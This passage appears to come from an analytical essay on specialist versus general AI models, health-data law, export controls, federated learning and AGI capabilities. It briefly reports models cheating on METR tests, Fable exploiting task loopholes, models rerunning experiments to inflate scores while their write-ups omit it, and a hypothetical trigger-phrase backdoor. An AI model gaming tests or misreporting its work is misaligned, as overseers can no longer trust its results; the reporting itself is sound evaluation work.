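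The penalty was much smaller in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), which gave further practice to a robot model that could already do many tasks. On average, models that practised a single task did slightly better than models that practised several. But for a similar improvement, 16 separate runs needed 2.9 times as many training steps as one run covering all 16 tasks. *FIERCE* (2026) cites a generalist called π0.7, whose developers report results comparable to those of specialised programs on selected tasks. *FIERCE* treats specialisation as a trade between performance and computation, since a small program is cheaper and faster to run but not automatically more capable.

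Training on many tasks helps most when the tasks share parts and each has too few examples. A robot has to judge distance and close its fingers gently whether it is picking up a cup or an egg, so practice with either can improve both. Sixteen specialists would each have to learn those parts separately, which probably accounts for some of the extra training steps.

Training a model on many tasks can worsen its performance if it is too small to learn them all. *RoboCasa365* (2026) trained four types of robot model on 300 kitchen tasks at once. Diffusion Policy, the type with the least capacity, did worst, while the large models that combine vision, language and action fitted the data better. So a finding that general models do badly may apply only to small ones.

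Tasks also interfere when they require different outputs for the same input, as in the Average Trap, unless the input shows which task it belongs to. Two hospitals with different rules could therefore share one message sorter if each message included the hospital's name.

A model trained on a narrow subject last may lose some of what it learned before, which researchers call forgetting. MedGemma lost little on general tests, which suggests that careful developers can limit forgetting.

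### Finance and consulting

The best-known specialised model in finance was BloombergGPT, which the data company Bloomberg announced in March 2023. It had 50 billion parameters and was trained on a mixture of financial and general text. OpenAI released the general-purpose GPT-4 in the same month, and researchers soon found it better at answering questions about company reports. The episode shows how quickly a bigger general model can overtake a specialist built from scratch. It does not show that financial data was useless, because Bloomberg's model was also smaller and trained with less computation.

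Companies now more often start from an existing model and tune it. Microsoft (2026) announced at its Build conference that a model it had tuned for tasks at the consulting firm McKinsey beat GPT-5.5 on quality at a tenth of the cost. The result is based on a win rate, which counts how often judges preferred an answer but not by how much, and Microsoft sells this kind of tuning. Still, it fits the hospital results, because a general model can't learn McKinsey's ways of working from the public internet.

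### Mathematics

General-purpose models have had their most striking success in mathematics. In July 2024, Google DeepMind used two programs designed for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, to solve four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Two years later, general models were proving famous conjectures.

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*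 (November 2026).

Other proofs that autumn came from very different areas of mathematics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (October 2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, a commercial product that people also use for everyday writing and programming.

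These proofs are strong evidence against the idea that hard intellectual work needs a system built for it. They don't show that a general model is better than the best possible specialist, because nobody ran a specialist of the same size on the same problems. Mathematics also suits general models unusually well, because much of it is public and a program like Lean can check any number of attempts, which lets a model train without a person marking its work. A hospital's sorting rules aren't public and can't be proved correct. Weather records are another special kind of data, and Google DeepMind still has a purpose-built model for hurricanes.

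### Microsoft's case for small specialists

In July 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argued in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* that the largest general models are unnecessary for most tasks and that a company should tune smaller ones for each product. He wrote that a Microsoft image model used in PowerPoint cut the cost of running graphics chips by up to 84% compared with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, and that a voice model for call centres cut it by up to 89%. He also wanted every model in a product to be replaceable, because a security problem or a political decision could make any of them unavailable, a risk already shown by the withdrawal of Anthropic's two best models that June.

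His main example was MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a model for finding software flaws. It works inside MDASH, a Microsoft system in which more than 100 AI agents search code for weaknesses, check them and write repairs. The CyberGym benchmark has about 1,500 tasks from real software projects, each requiring a system to produce an input that crashes a program by triggering a flaw. MDASH scored 95.95% on it, while competing models such as Anthropic's Mythos scored around 83%, according to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026).

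That score belongs to the whole system, which still sends its hardest tasks to OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, put the general model's share at 10% of tasks. Microsoft's David Weston told Axios that the specialist did about 95% of the work, which leaves about 5% for the general model. Both figures understate the general model's role, because it gets the tasks that the specialist would be most likely to fail.

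The general model can also take up much of the bill. Suppose a task costs 1 cent on the specialist and 10 cents on the general model, and a company sends 90 of every 100 tasks to the specialist. Those 90 cost 90 cents, and the other 10 cost a dollar. The company spends $1.90 instead of the $10 it would pay to use the general model for everything, but more than half of that $1.90 goes to the general model.

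The specialist seems to have raised the system's quality as well as lowered its price. Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that MDASH scored 88.4% before engineers replaced 80% of its models with the new one. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence for the specialist than the comparison with Mythos, because most of the surrounding software presumably stayed the same.

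On its own, the specialist looks much weaker. It scored 0.314 on CVEBench, a test of attacking web applications, and zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, a test of writing working attacks. Microsoft had trained it to refuse offensive work, so the zeros may partly reflect refusals, but a buyer still could not use it to write such attacks.

MDASH's lead over rivals on CyberGym also depends on the scoring method. Suleyman and Gallot explain that 95.95% is the "any crash" score, which counts an input that triggers any flaw. MDASH scored 90.4% when at least one of its attempts had to trigger the task's known flaw, and 86.3% when it had to choose a single attempt to submit. The rivals in Microsoft's chart scored between 83.2% and 85.6%, but the announcement doesn't specify which method produced those scores. If it was the strictest one, Microsoft's lead over the best rival was less than one point.

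In his July article, Suleyman presented the other headline claim, a halving of cost, alongside the comparison with Mythos. In the later announcement, the baseline for that saving is Microsoft's own previous version of MDASH, which ran on three OpenAI models. The saving may be real, but it is relative to one mixture of general models in one system.

In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst warns against reading much into small differences between top scores. In the version of the test that most companies use, the system receives a description of a flaw already found and repaired, whereas real defenders must look for unknown ones. depthfirst also gives figures that favour general models. The best single model scored 17.9% when the test came out in June 2025, and Mythos scored 83.1% in April 2026. A specialist that was well ahead of every general model in the summer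 of 2025 could have been behind by the following spring.

Kobsik (2026), in *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier*, doubts that Microsoft's small models can match the OpenAI models they partly replace. Microsoft partly concedes this by keeping a general model for the hard cases. The cybersecurity result supports using cheap specialists for routine work and an expensive general model for the rest.

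### When a specialist pays for itself

A specialised model saves money only if it handles enough queries to recover the cost of building it. If a company spends $200,000 on a specialised model that answers each query for 0.2 cents, and a general model of the same quality costs 1 cent per query, the company saves 0.8 cents per query. It recovers its money after $200,000 ÷ $0.008 = 25 million queries, which takes just over two years at a million queries a month.

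Prices are unlikely to stay fixed for two years. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September 2026 article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling 13-fold a year. If the general model in the example follows that trend and the specialist's price doesn't change, a query to the general model costs about 0.08 cents a year later. The specialist then costs more than twice as much to use, and the company loses any part of the $200,000 it has not yet recovered.

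| Hypothetical case | General model, per query | Specialist, per query | Saving from the specialist | Queries needed to recover $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's prices | 1 cent | 0.2 cents | 0.8 cents | 25 million |
| General price falls 13-fold | 0.077 cents | 0.2 cents | None (a loss of 0.123 cents) | Never |
| Both prices fall 13-fold | 0.077 cents | 0.015 cents | 0.062 cents | 325 million |

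The last row covers the possibility that the specialist's price could also fall, thanks to better chips and more efficient software. The specialist is still five times cheaper than the general model, but it saves so little on each query that the company needs 13 times as many queries to pay for it. When queries become very cheap, building and maintaining a separate model starts to make up most of the total cost.

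If the general model's price falls steadily at 13-fold a year, it drops below 0.2 cents after about seven and a half months. To recover $200,000 by then, the company would need about 9 million queries a month, or 67 million in all. Savings are largest at the start, so a specialist suits a company that already has a huge volume of one kind of query when the model is ready. Microsoft, unlike a single clinic, has that volume, with millions of people using Excel and GitHub.

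Epoch AI based the 13-fold figure on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, chess and puzzle games, looking for the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent in under 18 months. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that the calculation includes both the price of each piece of text and how much text a model has to generate to reach its answer, so a model with a low price per word would not count as cheap if it used too many words.

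The figure in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) is an average over five tests and works out at a price fall of 47% a quarter. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that differ even more, from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to more than 24-fold on another.

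Prices also fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that they fall 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. A company usually builds a specialised model for routine work that AI has been able to do for some time, so the slower rate may be the better guide. At that rate, the general model in the example takes about 12.5 months to become as cheap as the specialised one, and the company needs about 5.4 million queries a month to break even.

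Real buyers may gain even less from the fall in prices than this estimate suggests. It assumes that users always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough, but companies have to test a new model before they rely on it. Developers may also train models to do well on well-known benchmarks, which would make them look better value than they are at ordinary work. Buyers may also need a specialist for reasons other than price. A robot may need a model small enough to run on board, and a hospital may pay more for one suited to its rules.

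### Many products, few base models

Powerful models are still expensive to create, even as prices fall. Epoch AI, in *Our latest work*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 figure covers running models for customers as well as training them, but few organisations could afford even a small part of it.

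The cost of training a model is largely fixed, however many people use it. If a model costs $1 billion to train and answers a trillion queries, training adds 0.1 cents to the cost of each. A rival that spends the same amount but attracts 10 billion queries has to recover 10 cents from each. The larger supplier can charge less, which attracts more customers and lowers its cost per query again. These economies of scale push the market towards a few base models, the large models that other developers adapt.

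A company can build a specialist for $200,000 only because someone else has already paid to train the base model in language, programming and general knowledge. Developers can fine-tune one base model into many specialised products. Microsoft's cybersecurity, programming and Excel models, for example, all descend from its general-purpose MAI-Thinking-1. *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) traces the cybersecurity model to MAI-Code-1-Flash, a programming model that came from MAI-Thinking-1. *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) describes using the same programming model as the starting point for the Excel specialist.

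The number of specialised products is therefore a poor measure of how divided AI is. Thousands of them could depend on the same four or five base models, much as many brands of computer run the same operating system. For the same reason, a specialised model that beats a general one is often a general model itself, tuned and compared with an untuned one.

Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, reduce the power of the biggest suppliers. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models. A small company can build on one of these without paying or relying on OpenAI or Microsoft. But an open base model also costs a great deal to train, and a developer that gives it away has to fund it some other way, so there may be few open base models too.

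## How data ownership, law and national rivalry keep AI systems apart

Products built on the same base model can still be silos, because each works only with its owner's records, permissions and goals. Suppose a hospital and a health insurer use copies of the same model. The hospital lets its copy read doctors' notes and order tests, and instructs it to get patients treated quickly. The insurer lets its copy read claims and approve payments, and instructs it to pay only for treatment that the policy covers. When a patient needs a scan, each copy has access to only part of the case and can't act in the other's system. A more capable model would draw better conclusions from its own part, but it still couldn't read the rest. Even if the two organisations pooled their records, the copies would still have different goals.

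### Health-data law in Europe and the United States

Privacy law is one of the strongest barriers to sharing medical records between organisations. In the United States, the health-privacy law HIPAA lets hospitals share records for treatment without asking the patient, but it restricts many other uses. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection.

In 2025, the European Union adopted a further regulation, the European Health Data Space, to make sharing health data easier. It sets separate rules for using data in a patient's own care and for secondary uses such as research. The rules take effect in stages, according to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*.

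| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | The regulation begins to apply in general, and each country must have named the bodies that will decide on requests for secondary use |
| March 2029 | Countries exchange patient summaries, prescriptions and records of dispensed medicines; secondary use begins for most types of data |
| March 2031 | Exchange extends to scans, test results and discharge reports; secondary use extends to genetic and clinical-trial data, among others |
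| March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can apply to join the network for secondary use |

A patient summary includes allergies, so the regulation could help the woman whose reaction to an antibiotic is known at only one hospital. From March 2029, record software sold in the EU for handling patient summaries must be able to send and receive them in a common European format. Systems that hospitals build for themselves don't have to do this until 2031. Doctors at the second hospital could then find the allergy, and their AI model could use it if the hospital let the model read the summary. The regulation doesn't require makers of AI products to connect them to record software.

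Part of the network already exists. In March 2026, 17 member states and Norway were live on MyHealth@EU, which carries patient summaries and prescriptions across borders, according to a presentation by Raffaelli (2026) of the European Commission.

For secondary use, the regulation requires hospitals and other data holders to make 17 categories of data available, and the permitted purposes include training and testing AI. Applicants need a permit from a national health data access body and must work in a secure computing environment from which nobody can download personal data. A developer could therefore train a model on records from several countries without possessing them. The regulation forbids using the data to raise someone's insurance premiums, decide on job offers or advertise. People can opt out, though their data may still be used for some important public purposes.

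Officials have not yet decided when a trained model may leave one of these environments, which matters because a model can memorise parts of its training data and later reproduce them. The question came up at a workshop of about 130 representatives of member states, European projects and the Commission, according to ICT&health's *EHDS gaat van Europese regels naar uitvoering in de praktijk*. Countries may also add stricter safeguards for genetic data, so a researcher who wants genomes from five countries could face five sets of conditions.

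The United States has no equivalent national system of research permits. It relies mainly on information-blocking rules, which forbid record-software companies, exchanges and healthcare providers from unreasonably obstructing the flow of electronic health information. It also has TEFCA, a voluntary framework for exchanging records, which connects more than 100,000 organisations according to ExecutiveGov's *TEFCA Surpasses 1.7B Health Data Transactions* (2026).

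In October 2026, the federal health-technology regulator, ONC, relaxed some of its standards for record software. The information-blocking rules remain in force and investigations are under way, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). ONC decided not to adopt wording that would have expressly counted the actions of autonomous AI systems as access to and use of health information. The existing rules still apply when automated software is involved, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Fewer health information exchanges report information blocking, but some companies may still do it often, according to Olsen's *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (2026).

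The American system already moves records on a large scale, but a developer who wants training data usually has to negotiate with each holder. The European system will offer a common legal route to such data, and most of the data will be available through it from 2029.

### The value of exclusive data

When every company can rent the same capable model, data that no competitor has becomes more valuable. *Vital Signs* (2026), from the law firm Jones Day, warns buyers of digital health companies that competitors could easily copy some products because they are little more than prompts added to another company's model. It advises that the true value often lies in proprietary data, such as clinical records labelled by experts. An owner who shares those records gives away much of what makes the business worth buying. Cheap general models can therefore make companies more protective of their data,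 even as their AI products become more alike.

Under the European Health Data Space, a holder can't refuse a request simply because the data contain trade secrets. The holder must identify the sensitive parts and justify protecting them, and the access body can then attach conditions, such as a contract between the holder and the user. If a serious risk to the trade secrets remains, the access body must refuse access.

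Some protection for data owners is justified, because a company might not pay specialists to label 100,000 scans if its competitors could use the results for free. But it can also keep useful data from researchers who would never compete with the company, so case-by-case decisions make more sense than a blanket right to refuse to share.

### Incompatible records

Two hospitals with permission to exchange records may still be unable to use each other's. One might type "came out in a rash after penicillin" into a free-text note, while the other's prescription checker looks only for an allergy code and so doesn't raise an alarm. ICT&health's *EHDS* similarly argues that technical connections in the European network are not enough unless systems record and interpret data in comparable ways.

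American hospitals are partway through switching from C-CDA, a standard that packages a patient's information as a document, to FHIR, which lets software request individual items, such as a list of current medicines. ONC favours FHIR but has kept the C-CDA requirements for transfers of care until January 1, 2030, because the replacements are not yet mature for some uses, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

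Software also has to match each record it receives to the right patient. European countries identify patients in different ways, some more reliable than others. A wrong match could add one patient's allergies to another's record, so the EU is introducing common rules for proving identity as well as for exchanging data.

### National rivalry and security rules

Governments can divide the users of a single model by nationality. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and led the company to withdraw both models. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's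 *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access returned the next day.

A company that wants the whole world to use one system can be overruled by its own government. For 19 days, customers who had built their work around either model, including Americans, had to use something else. DW reported that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

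American politicians also worry about dependence on foreign models. On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a report on Chinese open models by their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. The chairmen found that American companies were adopting the models widely because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. Airbnb had used Alibaba's models in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The programming tool Cursor had based its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

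The committee chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and build up American open models. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, so companies may stop using them even where the law allows it. China could also deepen the separation, since the chairmen note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

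Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese AI with the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly right, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer withholds later versions, whereas Anthropic's customers lost a hosted model within hours. In that respect, a Chinese open model can be safer to rely on than an American closed one.

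The chairmen make a stronger case when they warn that ordinary tests may miss undesirable behaviour in a model. A developer could train a model to write flawed code only when a rare phrase appears, and a buyer might never test that phrase. But keeping Chinese models out of American companies wouldn't stop attackers from using them, since anyone can download a model like DeepSeek's. The report itself describes a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

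Individual companies also keep outside AI away for security reasons. The Record, which published Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, also reported in November that United Airlines, citing cyber threats, would block customers from using AI agents. An agent that can book a flight for its owner needs access that a criminal's agent could also exploit. An airline that can't tell the two apart has reason to block all agents, though this is a crude measure.

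### Training a shared model without pooling records

Federated learning is a way for several organisations to train one model while each keeps its records. A typical version has four steps:

1. A coordinating server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records.
3. Each hospital sends its updated parameters back to the server, but no records.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and sends out the result as the new model.

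The hospitals repeat these steps until the model stops improving. Google researchers introduced the standard method, federated averaging, in 2016. Its formula is:

w = Σ (nₖ/n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of parameters that hospital k sends back, nₖ is the number of records it trained on, n is the total number of records, and w is the new shared model.

Suppose hospital A has 8,000 records and hospital B has 2,000, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The model has one parameter, which starts at 0.50. The best value for A's patients is 0.70 and the best for B's is 0.10. In each round, each hospital's local training moves the parameter halfway to that hospital's best value.

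| Round | Start | After training at A | After training at B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The average is 0.58, which is 0.12 from A's best value but 0.48 from B's. If error grows with the square of the distance, B's extra error is 16 times A's. Differences between hospitals' data therefore cause the same kind of compromise as the Average Trap, and the smaller hospital gets most of the extra error. B could tune the shared model further on its own records, or the hospitals could give the model more information about what makes their patients different.

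Federated learning has worked across many institutions. In 2022, Sarthak Pati and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* that 71 sites on six continents had trained a model on scans from 6,314 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The model was 33% better than one trained only on public scans at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons can target. The public set was much smaller, so the result shows that more data helps, not that federated training works as well as pooling the records. In Europe, participants at the workshop on the European Health Data Space thought similar methods were promising but would need common technical designs and agreed privacy and security rules.

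Keeping records at the hospital doesn't guarantee that they stay private. A hospital might train a model that predicts a patient's length of stay as a × age + b × temperature + c. One training step on one patient might change a, b and c by 0.07, 0.039 and 0.001. In the usual training method, the change in a is the change in c multiplied by the patient's age, and the change in b is the change in c multiplied by the patient's temperature. Anyone who sees the three changes can divide the first two by the third and learn that the patient is 70 and has a temperature of 39 degrees.

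Updates from thousands of patients are much harder to decode, but researchers have reconstructed images from larger models' updates when those updates were based on only a few images. Hospitals can encrypt their updates so that the server can read only the total, or add random noise to them, though too much noise makes the model less accurate.

A more basic limit is that federated learning produces a shared model, not a shared decision. The two hospitals in the antibiotic example already have the same model. Training it together might make it better at recognising allergic reactions, but to learn about this woman's reaction, the second hospital would still need her record or a message from the first, perhaps through one of the protocols that let AI agents communicate.

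### Which barriers better AI could lower

More capable AI could help most with incompatible formats. A language model can read the note about penicillin and propose the right allergy code. It can also infer that a blood glucose of 5.5 is in millimoles per litre, because 5.5 in the other common unit, milligrams per decilitre, would be dangerously low. But if a note mentions only a bad reaction to "an antibiotic", even a better model can't recover the drug's name.

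Better translation between systems may not make them work together well. Amy Gleason, a senior US health official, has warned that adding AI to fragmented healthcare systems could speed up their existing inefficiencies, ExecutiveGov reports. For example, a hospital's model could write appeals against refused payments in seconds, and an insurer's model could reject them just as fast.

Even if a more capable model can determine that another hospital's notes would help a patient, it still needs legal permission to read them. Better AI also strengthens the case for some privacy rules. A capable model that can search the web might identify a patient from a record that omits the name but gives a rare disease, a year of birth and a small town. Patients who fear that an employer or insurer could learn about their condition may tell their doctors less.

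Exchange networks also need rules because some participants abuse them. In a court case involving the record-software company Epic, GuardDog Telehealth admitted to sharing records improperly, according to Healthcare Dive's *Interoperability*.

Progress in AI could make commercial and national rivalry worse. Companies have more reason to buy exclusive data when AI can get more out of it, and The Record reported in November 2026 that a judge had approved the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google. The June export order applied to Anthropic's most capable models, so progress in AI gave the government a reason to restrict access. Some restriction is reasonable if a model could help foreign attackers break into hospitals or power stations. A rule that shuts out every foreigner, including the company's own foreign staff, is much harder to justify on those grounds.

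Barriers that only tie customers to a supplier are the hardest to justify. Patients gain no privacy when their hospital can't move its records to a better product. The European Health Data Space will ban features in record software that make it unduly hard to export data to a replacement product.

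## What an advance toward AGI would have to supply, and whether it would lead to one system

Most improvements in AI would leave privacy law and rivalry in place, but people who expect AI to stay divided often make an exception for AGI. They assume that today's models lack abilities only a major advance could supply, and that a system with those abilities would bring the separate ones together. Researchers often say that models can't yet learn continuously after training, remember over long periods, work reliably on long tasks, handle physical objects or do original research.

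### Learning, memory and physical skill

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it learns nothing lasting from its work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave models a problem that a recent paper had solved. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had not been exposed to the paper. Models released a few months later seemed to have learned its details, probably because their developers had trained them on newer data.

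A model that learned continuously could take in new information between releases. This could unify AI or divide it, depending on whether the developer combines what each copy of the model learns. Suppose a hospital and an insurer start with identical copies. If each copy learns only from its owner's cases, the two will have learned different things after a year and become separate models. If the developer merges the lessons from every copy, one model could learn from thousands of institutions, but those institutions would have to let their patients' and customers' information shape a model that outsiders use.

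AI agents already have a partial form of durable memory, since they can save notes to a file and read them weeks later. An agent still has to judge what to save and find the right note when it needs it. Better memory would help one system run a project for months, but a second system would gain nothing unless the owner of the notes gave it access.

Most tests reveal little about this ability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks need little background knowledge, so the results are closer to what a new employee could do than to what someone who knows the project could do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. The models may have failed partly because they didn't know how the organisation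 works, but poor judgement or careless mistakes could also be the cause.

Physical skill would let one model work in kitchens and hospital wards as well as offices. The better of the two general programs in the UniDex-ViTac experiments still failed in almost a third of its trials, which is far too often for a machine that hands out medicines. Even perfect physical skill wouldn't connect systems with different owners. Two companies' delivery robots, for example, could use the same model and still compete for the same lift.

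### Reliability over long tasks

The more a single system controls, the more damage one mistake can do, so an all-encompassing AI would have to be very reliable. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

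P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours. The time horizon h is the task length at which that chance is one half, and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's previous set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the autumn of 2028.

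The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to an earlier version of the chart because a 50% success rate is a low bar. If β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about seven hours, 95% on tasks of about 85 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about 16 minutes. A system that made a serious mistake in one of every hundred short tasks would be too unreliable to run a city's water supply.

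A model can also distort the measurement by cheating, which means exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR got a horizon of about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust.

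OpenAI's records of its own research suggest that AI is less reliable at real work than the formula predicts. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the company's figures. In October 2026, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. With a 27-hour horizon and a β of 1, the formula predicts about 90% for a three-hour task.

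In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that tests with clear right answers make AI look far more capable than it is at messy work. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and OpenAI's staff may have given their agents harder tasks as the agents improved, but the gap is large. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a manager can give an AI a three-day assignment and expect it back finished.

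METR's November tests also included work that requires judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness may not last, because Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

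### Original research

The ability to do original research matters most, because a system that had it might discover how to supply the other missing abilities. In a test called InnovationEval, Epoch AI asked models to invent a new method of post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text. Owen and Bye compared the results with self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a method from a human-written paper. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

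GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and analyse the results. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI accounted for the extra time and excluded gains that didn't come from the method itself, the figure fell to 15%. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

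Both models also repeated almost identical experiments many times, which can produce a high score by luck. If a useless method's score typically varies by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its true level on average. Transcripts show that both models had recognised this problem. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them, so a person would have to check everything such a system reported.

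Newer models that apparently knew about SDPO did not match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. These models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one. But this was a single problem, and Epoch AI compared the models with a paper that had succeeded. Many human researchers would also fail to invent something as good with 3,000 hours of computing.

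In other tests, AI has made small but real contributions. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had spent about $2,500 in labour for each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. With up to $10,000 to spend on each run, GPT-5.5 improved speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The AI was cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300, and some models were not cheaper at any budget.

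*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest involving an image network. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly shortened the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas and also exploited loopholes in the task.

OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. But one specialist in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

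The proofs of famous conjectures in the autumn of 2026 show that models can do highly original work when a computer can check the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the clearest acceleration in AI progress was in programming and mathematics, where results are easiest to check. Progress may be slower in fields such as medicine, where an experiment can take years and still give an ambiguous result.

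### Whether AGI needs a new idea

In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about 76% of the 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The time horizon has since grown from about one hour to as much as 27 hours. This does not prove the majority wrong, because besides making models larger, developers trained them on problems with checkable answers and connected them to other software. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as programs that run and check code. If these additions count as new ideas, the sceptics were right that AI needed some. Otherwise they are ordinary engineering, and current approaches have gone much further than most respondents probably expected.

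Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. LeCun thinks AI needs a different kind of model, a world model, which predicts how a situation will change after an action. A machine can then compare several actions before it chooses one. For example, a robot about to move a full glass could predict that a quick turn will spill the water and a slow one won't. LeCun wants world models to ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact shape of a splash. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company, AMI Labs, to build them.

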